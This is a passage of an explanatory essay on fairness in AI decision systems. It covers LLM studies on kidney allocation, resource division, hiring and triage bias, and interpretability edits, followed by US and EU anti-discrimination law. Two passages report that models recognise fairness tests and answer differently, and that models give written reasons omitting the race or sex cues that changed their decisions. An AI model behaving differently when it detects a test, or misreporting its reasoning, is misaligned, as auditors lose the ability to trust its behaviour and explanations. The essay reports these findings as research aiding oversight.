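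Most of that difference comes from patients who had no way of knowing the risks. Models rated them much less responsible than patients who knew, while people rated the two groups almost the same. When the patient knew the risks, the models' average responsibility rating was 5.1, close to people's, yet they still gave the kidney to the other patient only 24% of the time. So models and people differ on who should get the kidney even when they roughly agree about responsibility.

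The researchers also conclude that reasoning widens the gap, but they tested only seven models both with and without reasoning. Across those seven, reasoning raised the rate of random choices from 81.5% to 88%. Two models account for most of the change, and the other five hardly ever favoured the patient without the habit, with or without reasoning.

### Misalignment or a defensible principle?

Hosseini and colleagues call the result a "systematic normative misalignment", though they do not claim that people's answers are right. There is a good case for the models' choice. If both patients need the kidney equally and would benefit equally, they differ only in blame. Someone who thinks blame should not affect medical care has no reason to prefer either, and a lottery respects the patients' equal claims. Nearly three in ten people in the human study also chose at random. It also seems reasonable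 to blame a patient less for a risk they could not have known about, and the models look better than the people on that point.

The models' preference for deciding randomly depends to some extent on how someone asks the question, and a principle should not depend much on that. The main experiment put many cases and questions to a model in one conversation. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. In a test of several models, the models chose the third option 79% of the time when it was labeled "decide randomly" and 59% of the time when it was labeled "decline to choose".

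An apparent inconsistency in how Claude Haiku 4.5 treated smoking is easier to defend. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model chose at random in every kidney and lung cancer case involving smoking, but gave a hip replacement to the non-smoker 85% of the time. The hip case descriptions included the fact that smoking complicates recovery from surgery, so smoking affected how much the patient would benefit as well as how much they were to blame.

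Whether this counts as misalignment depends on whose rule the model is supposed to follow. If a hospital's policy gave some weight to past behaviour, a model that did not apply the policy would be misaligned with the hospital, even if the principle it applied instead were better. The experiment did not include such a policy, so it shows what models do by default, not whether they would follow one. The default still matters because a doctor who sees a model describe a patient as responsible may assume that its recommendation takes this into account.

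### Models that would not toss a coin

A year earlier, *Who Gets the Kidney?* had found nearly the opposite. Models could choose a coin toss in 14 comparisons between patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependants. Most models hardly ever chose it, while people chose it much more often. Replacing the coin toss with options such as "Both patients are too similar" made little difference.

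Hosseini and colleagues argue that the two results are compatible because age or general health could be a legitimate reason to prefer one patient in the older comparisons, whereas blame was the only possible reason in their own cases. This is probably part of the explanation, but in some of the older comparisons the patients differed only in how much they drank, and models generally chose the lighter drinker. Perhaps the models treated drinking as a sign of worse medical prospects, which the newer cases ruled out. The two studies also tested different models, with only Llama 3.3 70B appearing in both. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving old and new models the same pairs of patients, with and without a statement that drinking makes no medical difference.

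The older models also tended to decide by a single attribute. In the eight-patient comparison that Freedman and colleagues had given to people, two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age or health. People also cared most about age, but they sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

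*Who Gets the Kidney?* also tests fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. After fine-tuning on 3,960 human choices, Qwen-3-14B correctly predicted 77% of other choices by the same people, up from 58%. But a decision tree, a much simpler kind of model that people can often read, reached 78% with the same data.

Fine-tuning also taught models to choose the coin toss, but often in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin tosses came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person wanted a toss.

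### Dividing a treasure

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge divisions of goods from a recipient's point of view. In one example, four pirates divide ten items. The model plays a pirate who values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to him. His share is proportional because it is worth more than a quarter of the total, $59. The researchers then ask whether he finds his share acceptable.

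Each model gave 1,500 judgments, and the researchers compared each one with the answer of a person who had seen the same question. Agreement ranged from 55% to 67%. Each question had two possible answers, but people often disagreed with each other, which limited how high agreement could go. If people split 70 to 30 on a question, a model that always gives the same answer can match at most 70% of them. More capable models did not agree with people more often. Phi-4-14B, a small model, agreed with them 67% of the time, compared with 61% for the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

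Models and people ranked the fairness standards in a similar order, with envy-freeness at the top. But most models were stricter, often rejecting divisions that met only a weaker standard, such as the maximin share. The table shows how often people and three of the models accepted a division. In the last row, declining to swap counts as accepting. The first two rows cover a narrower set of divisions than the last two.

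| | People | Phi-4-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only their own items | 80% | 36% | 33% | 33% |
| Sees everyone's items | 86% | 69% | 14% | 19% |
| Asked if the share is acceptable | 73% | 63% | 25% | 30% |
| Asked whether to swap | 31% | 26% | 46% | 26% |

A negotiator that applies a fairness rule strictly may reject every possible agreement. When the two clinics had to divide a scanner, a freezer and a van, no division was envy-free or proportional, so insisting on either standard would have left them with nothing.

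Wording affected both people's and models' answers. Asking about a swap instead of an acceptable share lowered people's acceptance by 42 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Terra's by only 4, but raised DeepSeek-R1's by 21. The wording also seemed to change the standard the models applied. In their written reasoning, three models mostly compared the share with a proportional or envy-free one when asked about acceptability. When asked about swapping, they mostly considered the pirate's own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. A designer who rewords a question could therefore change the fairness standard without meaning to.

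When a swap would benefit both sides, every model made it more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. But a fair number of people gave up value to help someone else, which most models never did.

Han and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the human answers. On some questions, Phi-4-14B then agreed with people more often, but mainly by giving the most common answer whether or not the division was fair. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on swap questions fell by more than 40%. The researchers attribute these results to the small amount of human data. More data might help, but training a model to give one answer to each question would still hide disagreement among the people it is meant to represent.

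### A real waiting list

Murray and colleagues also used records from the US transplant waiting list to see how three models choose between real candidates. For each of 20 kidneys, the models considered 15 medically suitable patients. In one task, the model picked a single patient. In the other, it ranked all 15, and the researchers scored each patient by rank, from 14 for first place to 0 for last.

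The results for different groups depended on what the prompt included. When it left out blood type, height and weight, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose women more often than their share of the candidates, and Gemini 2.0 Pro chose men more often. When it included everything, all three models came closer to the actual shares.

The effect of leaving medical details out of the prompt also depended on the task. When asked to rank all the candidates, all three models put more Black candidates near the top without those details. But when asked to pick only one candidate, Gemini chose Black candidates less often without them. A hospital that tested a model on only one task could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

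We can't tell from these figures whether the models discriminated. The patients also differed in waiting time and distance from the donor, and either could be a good reason to choose one patient over another. The researchers also used only 20 kidneys, and reached 300 trials for each set of details by shuffling and repeating the lists.

### Do instructions against bias hold?

An obvious way to constrain a language model is to tell it not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions, from a brief reminder about the law to a detailed set of principles. The models decided whom to interview based on résumés that differed only in details signalling race or sex.

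In simple prompts, the instructions kept racial gaps close to zero. The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers pages, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. All these gaps favoured Black candidates and hardly changed when the researchers removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

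Asking the model for reasons before its answer removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. An employer could easily add a limit like that without realising that they needed to test for bias again.

*RupeeBias* (2026) tests the financial guidance that models give to people in India, with and without the instruction "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased." The instruction usually reduced differences between groups, but increased them in some models.

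Asking for step-by-step reasoning can backfire too. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used hospital records to ask five models how urgently emergency patients needed care, then changed the patient's sex and first name and counted how often the urgency level changed. Step-by-step reasoning made changes more common in four of the five models and reduced all five models' agreement with the urgency levels that hospital staff had assigned.

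Removing personal details worked better in the emergency cases. Without the patient's name, age and sex, Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, almost the same as when it was given the same case twice. This is expected, since the two versions are then nearly identical. Agreement with hospital staff fell by only about 2%. But other details can reveal who someone is. When Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges.

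### Editing the model instead

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing how a model represents race and sex internally. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over many texts about Black people and, separately, over many texts about white people. The difference between the two averages is roughly the direction along which the model distinguishes the groups.

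Let $v$ be one of the lists, $u$ the direction, scaled to length 1, and $b$ the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. The edit is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

If the groups' average positions are 2 and 6, the edit moves every position to 4 and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. The researchers applied it at every layer while the model was reading and answering, and did the same for sex.

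The edit usually reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It worked with realistic company details and with the college networks, although the researchers had found the directions using simpler, artificial examples. The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

For a single trait, the edit guarantees that everyone has the same position along one direction. It doesn't guarantee equal decisions, because the model may also represent race or sex in other ways. The edit also requires access to the model's internal workings, so the researchers could use it only on openly available models, and an employer that rents a closed model could not use it. Removing the information isn't always desirable either. An emergency doctor may need to know a patient's sex to interpret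 their symptoms.

### What tests with swapped names can show

Swapping only the name is a good way to test whether the name affects a decision. Suppose there are $n$ pairs of identical applications, one with a typically white name and one with a typically Black name. Let $n_W$ be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the white-named applicant, and $n_B$ the number in which it accepts only the Black-named one. The gap in acceptance rates, with an approximate 95% margin of error when the gap is small, is

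$$\frac{n_W-n_B}{n} \;\pm\; 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{n_W+n_B}}{n}.$$

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 such pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points with a margin of error of 0.3. With only 500 pairs, the margin of error would have been about 2.1 points, so the test could easily have missed the gap.

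Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini, had no clear gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but only one of their models came from 2023. Karvonen and Marks also found a gap in favour of Black names.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They made 36 comparisons between racial groups or between sexes, and no gap remained statistically significant after they corrected for that number. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, any demographic difference they measured. In hiring rankings, they could rule out a racial penalty as large as the biggest one in an earlier study of charitable aid, but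 they could not rule out one that large in lending or triage.

This is encouraging, but the prompts were short and left out the kind of company detail that brought the gaps back in Karvonen and Marks's tests. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found little or no name-based bias in four models that screened résumés against job descriptions, even with Indian surnames associated with caste. Other irrelevant details may matter more than names. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), which covers ten kinds of decision, signals of authority changed 5.8% of decisions and demographic details changed 2.2%.

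Models can often tell that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of the same application under different names, the models always declared a tie. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby. In both cases, when asked about the request's purpose, they usually described it as a fairness or bias test. A tie between identical applications is therefore very weak evidence of how a model treats real ones. The researchers avoided this problem by having the models rank applications of different quality, with the names balanced across them.

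Comparing groups of applicants can mislead if their applications aren't equally strong. In one check, Black-named applicants seemed to do 0.32 points worse on a five-point scale, but they had been paired with weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

The average gap can also be small when many individual decisions change. In the emergency test, Nemotron-3-Super gave the male and female versions of a patient different urgency levels 43.8% of the time. The changes went in both directions almost equally often, so most of them would cancel out in an average. When DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the two versions differently, it rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man, yet its ratings were about equally well calibrated against hospital admissions for both sexes.

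A model could pass every name test and still fail the usual group criteria. Suppose a language model produced the scores for the 600-place programme, and changing an applicant's name or group never changed a score. The programme would still select 62.5% of the people in A who would benefit and only 20.8% of those in B. A name test doesn't show who would benefit, and it leaves the rest of the application unchanged, including anything that past discrimination has affected. To check equalized odds, an institution needs data on real applicants and their outcomes. Running the same case a hundred times doesn't help, because it measures only how much the model's answers vary.

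### Stated reasons and actual choices

A language model can explain its decisions, but the explanation may leave out what affected them. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when they altered the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have found no sign of bias.

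Reasons that sound principled have the same problem. Hosseini and colleagues examined explanations for 279 kidney decisions in which a model had rated the patient as highly responsible but still chosen at random. In 97% of them, the model acknowledged the patient's responsibility and then appealed to fairness or equal treatment. The researchers conclude that the models deliberately set responsibility aside. They may be right, but the explanations can't establish it, especially since they were sorted mostly by keyword search and two of the five models gave only a visible explanation, not their internal reasoning.

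A more informative test is to change the fact given as the reason for a model's decision and see whether the decision changes. If the stated reason for choosing at random is that two patients would benefit equally, researchers can give one of them a better prognosis. If the model still chooses at random, equal benefit was probably not the real reason. The hip replacement cases are a rough version of this test, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its choice in them.

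Roy and colleagues found that models' decisions also diverged from their stated reasons in hiring. Their results suggest that employers should be careful about what kind of answer they ask a model for, because numerical scores generally distinguished better from worse qualifications more reliably than pass-or-fail answers, and comparisons between candidates depended on which candidate appeared first.

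Scores also let an institution keep the fairness rule outside the model. A language model could score each application, and an ordinary program could then fill the places using separate cut-offs, reserved places or a lottery. The institution would get the same guarantees as with any other score, provided it had measured how the scores relate to outcomes in each group. It would have to measure this again whenever it changed the prompt or the supplier updated the model.

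## What does the law require or forbid?

An employer could score applicants with a language model and then give each group its own cut-off to equalise error rates. In the United States, doing this by race or sex would almost certainly be illegal, even if the employer's only aim was fairness. But an employer that ignores a large gap between groups may also be breaking the law.

### Different treatment and unequal effects

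Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employers from treating people worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate treatment, and it requires a discriminatory motive. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court recognised another kind of discrimination, disparate impact. A neutral rule can be illegal if it harms one group more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991.

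A disparate-impact case has up to three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice, such as a test, causes a disparity.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that meets its needs with less disparity.

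Separate cut-offs can remove the disparity, but whether a given score is good enough then depends on a person's race or sex. The 1991 act specifically bans employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs because of any trait protected by Title VII.

### The New Haven firefighters

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned an employer caught between the two ideas. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to design the exams, and the firm's staff had interviewed officers and ridden along with them to learn what the jobs involved. These were the results for lieutenant:

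| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 43 | 19 | 15 |
| Passed | 25 | 6 | 3 |
| Pass rate | 58.1% | 31.6% | 20% |
| Pass rate divided by the white rate | 1 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The city had eight vacancies, and under its rules only the top ten scorers, all of them white, could fill them. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. The city threw the results out, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed sued.

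They won by five votes to four. The majority held that the city had rejected the results because of the race of the people who did best, which was disparate treatment. An employer can do this to avoid a disparate-impact claim only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The gap in pass rates was not enough without strong evidence that the exams were not properly related to the job, or that the city was turning down an equally valid alternative. The city had neither, and had not taken up the firm's offer of detailed information about the exams' validity.

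The city argued that it could have given the oral exam more weight. If the written exam had counted for 30% instead of 60%, two Black candidates could have been considered for lieutenant and one for captain. The majority saw no evidence that this weighting was equally valid, and warned that switching to it could have broken the ban on adjusting scores by race. It took a similar view of rounding scores to the nearest whole number after seeing the results in order to raise minority candidates' ranks.

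The majority said that employers may still consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. This seems to allow a designer to consider disparities when choosing inputs or a target label. It is less clear how it applies to a constraint used during training, where the designer uses race to shape the model but the finished model does not use it.

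Justice Scalia, who agreed with the result, suggested that an employer who designs a hiring process to reach a racial quota is still discriminating intentionally, "just one step up the chain". He also questioned whether disparate-impact law was compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, since it often pushes employers to make decisions based on the racial results.

### The four-fifths test

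The last row of the table is a four-fifths calculation. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. On the captain exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates, which gives a ratio of 0.59 for each of those two groups.

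The 0.8 test resembles demographic parity with a tolerance, but it only helps to identify disparities that need a justification. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 can still win by showing that its selection test is valid and that no better alternative is available. Courts treat 0.8 as a rule of thumb, so an employer with a ratio of 0.85 can lose.

The ratio also depends on what the employer counts. If a system accepts 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.84, although the system rejects the second group four times as often. If New Haven had counted the candidates eligible for the vacant lieutenant jobs instead of those who passed, the ratio would have been zero for both minority groups. The ratio is also unstable when a group is small. Only eight Black candidates took the captain exam, and two more passes would have raised their ratio from 0.59 to 0.98.

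Suppose the 600-place programme were an employer filling 600 jobs. It selects 25% of A and 5% of B, so B's selection rate is 0.2 times A's. To raise that ratio to 0.8, the employer could move 167 jobs from A to B, which would reduce successes from 300 to about 233. But if A and B were racial groups, choosing people by group would be disparate treatment.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

The programme might have a better option. Suppose a new test could identify 300 people among B's low scorers who have a 50% chance of success. There would then be 900 applicants with a 50% chance, 500 in A and 400 in B. A lottery among them would select about 333 people from A and 267 from B. The expected number of successes would still be 300, and the ratio would rise to 0.8 without anyone's group affecting the draw.

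An employer that refused to use such a test could lose a case it would have won before the test existed. Title VII penalises an employer for refusing a suitable alternative, not for failing to look for one, but the risk of a lawsuit is a good reason to look. The statute sets no limit on how much more an alternative may cost and no minimum for how much disparity it must remove.

A less discriminatory alternative also need not satisfy any of the usual statistical criteria. In the lottery, the true positive rate would be about 42% in A and 56% in B, so the lottery would still violate equal opportunity, now to A's disadvantage. An auditor can check equal opportunity or calibration by examining one system, but has to compare that system with others that could do the same job to find out whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

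American employers may not set separate cut-offs for different groups, which rules out some of the technical remedies that reduce accuracy least. Rodolfa and colleagues used such cut-offs to equalise true positive rates in four public programmes with almost no loss of accuracy. Changing the target label is legally safer. When Obermeyer and colleagues predicted chronic conditions instead of health-care costs, Black patients made up a larger share of the highest-risk group, and the change did not require any patient's score to depend on race.

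### American law in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025, President Trump directed agencies by executive order to give such enforcement low priority. The Federal Trade Commission gave up these cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The agency argued that the cases exceeded its authority and effectively required companies to make decisions based on race. The second argument is close to Scalia's objection.

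The EEOC is also withdrawing guidance and collecting less data. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, probably the ones that contain the four-fifths test, had gone to the White House for review. In December, the commission voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). It had argued that the reports were unnecessary and might even encourage discrimination (Greene, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, 2026). The commission had used the reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, although they couldn't be used to calculate selection rates because they covered employees rather than applicants.

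An executive order cannot repeal the 1991 act, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. The best-known case about AI is *Mobley v. Workday*, a proposed class action from 2023 against a company whose software screens job applicants for many employers. The plaintiffs say the software discriminates against Black applicants, women and people over 40.

On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let most of the plaintiffs' newer claims against Workday go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She rejected Workday's argument that California's anti-discrimination laws did not cover people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. Her reason was that Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its Californian headquarters. If that reasoning stands, a company that screens applicants worldwide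 could be liable under the law of its home state. Lin also allowed a claim that the software rejects people based on signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

Lin has not decided whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says its technology looks only at qualifications, not at protected traits such as race, age or disability. That is a reasonable answer to a charge of disparate treatment, but a system can have a disparate impact without using any of those traits. Workday also says it tests its tools for harm to protected groups, which is more relevant to a charge of disparate impact.

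Colorado's 2024 AI act would have gone further than federal law by requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". xAI challenged the act, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state repealed the act in May, before it took effect. The replacement drops the duty of care, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

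The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mainly covers information and appeals. It applies to automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or public benefits, though it exempts many health-care organisations from most of its duties. Organisations must tell people in advance that they use such a system and, if the result is unfavourable, explain the system's role within 30 days. People can correct wrong data about themselves, but the act does not require anyone to correct a score or prediction. They can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained for the task, have the authority to change the decision and not simply default to the system's output.

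The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the lawsuit could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Business groups have also asked the state's attorney general to revisit his draft rules, partly because businesses would have little time to comply, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports.

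### The European Union's AI Act

European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and the AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Shrishak and Pénicaud (2025), in *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination*, list areas where systems may count as high-risk, including employment, education, welfare, law enforcement and essential services. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document their systems and make human oversight possible. They must also examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them. Public bodies and some companies must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

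These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Monitaur, which sells software for managing AI risks, describes a "16-month runway", which would put the new date in December 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed that date, along with August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Checking whether a system meets a group fairness criterion requires data on who belongs to which group, but European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such information to detect and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. Developers must limit who can see the information, keep it from other organisations and delete it once they have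 corrected the bias. This permission helps only if developers can obtain the data, and many applicants will never have stated their ethnicity.

Shrishak and Pénicaud warn that some organisations may claim their automated systems do not meet the act's definition of AI. They urge equality bodies, the public institutions that combat discrimination, to read the definition broadly. Otherwise, a simple scoring formula could fall outside the act even though it does the same job as a system the act covers.

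### A lawful system can still be unfair

An organisation can comply with these laws by avoiding certain kinds of discrimination or following certain procedures, even if its system makes more mistakes about one group than another. Without the new test, the 600-place programme could probably defend its selections as an employer, because its scores are accurate and there is no better way to choose. Yet someone in B who would succeed is only a third as likely to be selected as someone in A who would succeed. The 1,900 low scorers in B include people from the countryside, and Title VII does not protect rural applicants as a group.

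Passing the four-fifths test is also weak evidence of fairness. The pymetrics models passed it for Black applicants overall but failed it for many individual positions. Colorado's lawmakers seem to have recognised that following procedures is different from treating people fairly. Their act states that compliance is no defence to a claim under another law, so an employer could send every notice on time and still be liable for discrimination.

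Breaking the law does not always mean treating people unfairly, either. If an American employer followed Long's advice and set separate cut-offs by race because the same mistake harmed one group more, it would break the law even if Long's argument were sound.

### Should a considered trade-off be enough?

Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, describe a court choosing among three tools for predicting which defendants would be dangerous if released. The first is fairly accurate but tends to overstate the risk for Black and male defendants. The second has no such bias but makes slightly more mistakes about everyone. The third is as accurate as the first and as unbiased as the second, but it needs more sensitive personal data. They say no official framework they examined tells the court which to choose. The AI Act, for example, demands accuracy, privacy and protection from bias without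 ranking them.

Bambauer and Zarsky call this an abdication by lawmakers, and complain that officials then criticise whichever kind of unfairness remains. One of their examples is a White House document that accused a lender of charging graduates of a historically Black university more. The evidence came from three invented applicants, who had attended Howard, New Mexico State and New York University. Bambauer and Zarsky ask whether the accusation of racial bias would hold if the lender offered the same terms to graduates of Howard and the University of Idaho, which is mostly white and has similar entry standards and career prospects.

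They propose that developers make such trade-offs deliberately. Where the law sets no clear priority, they think a system based on a well-considered trade-off should count as "fair enough". They do not excuse needless flaws, such as using cost to measure illness, because a developer can fix these without making the system worse in other ways.

This would let developers know in advance what the law expects and take account of how much harm each kind of mistake does in a particular setting. But it leaves a public question to whoever builds the system. Two agencies could make opposite choices about the same people, and both choices would be acceptable. A developer could also write a thoughtful justification for the option that suited it best.

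Legislators could set the priorities instead, since voters can remove them from office. A single ranking for every use would be a mistake, but they could set one for each field. The ban on separate cut-offs in hiring is already a rule of this kind. It is clear and predictable, but it also rules out the method that equalises true positive rates with the least loss, even when that loss would be tiny. Colorado's experience suggests that such rules are also politically difficult, since its much vaguer duty of care did not last long enough to take effect.

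The case for legislation is strongest when people cannot go elsewhere, as with welfare or pretrial detention. Amsterdam did much of what Bambauer and Zarsky recommend, but went ahead with its system over the Participation Council's objections. A law could have settled beforehand whether the city was allowed to use such a system and how many wrongful investigations were acceptable. It could also have required a live trial instead of leaving that decision to the city.
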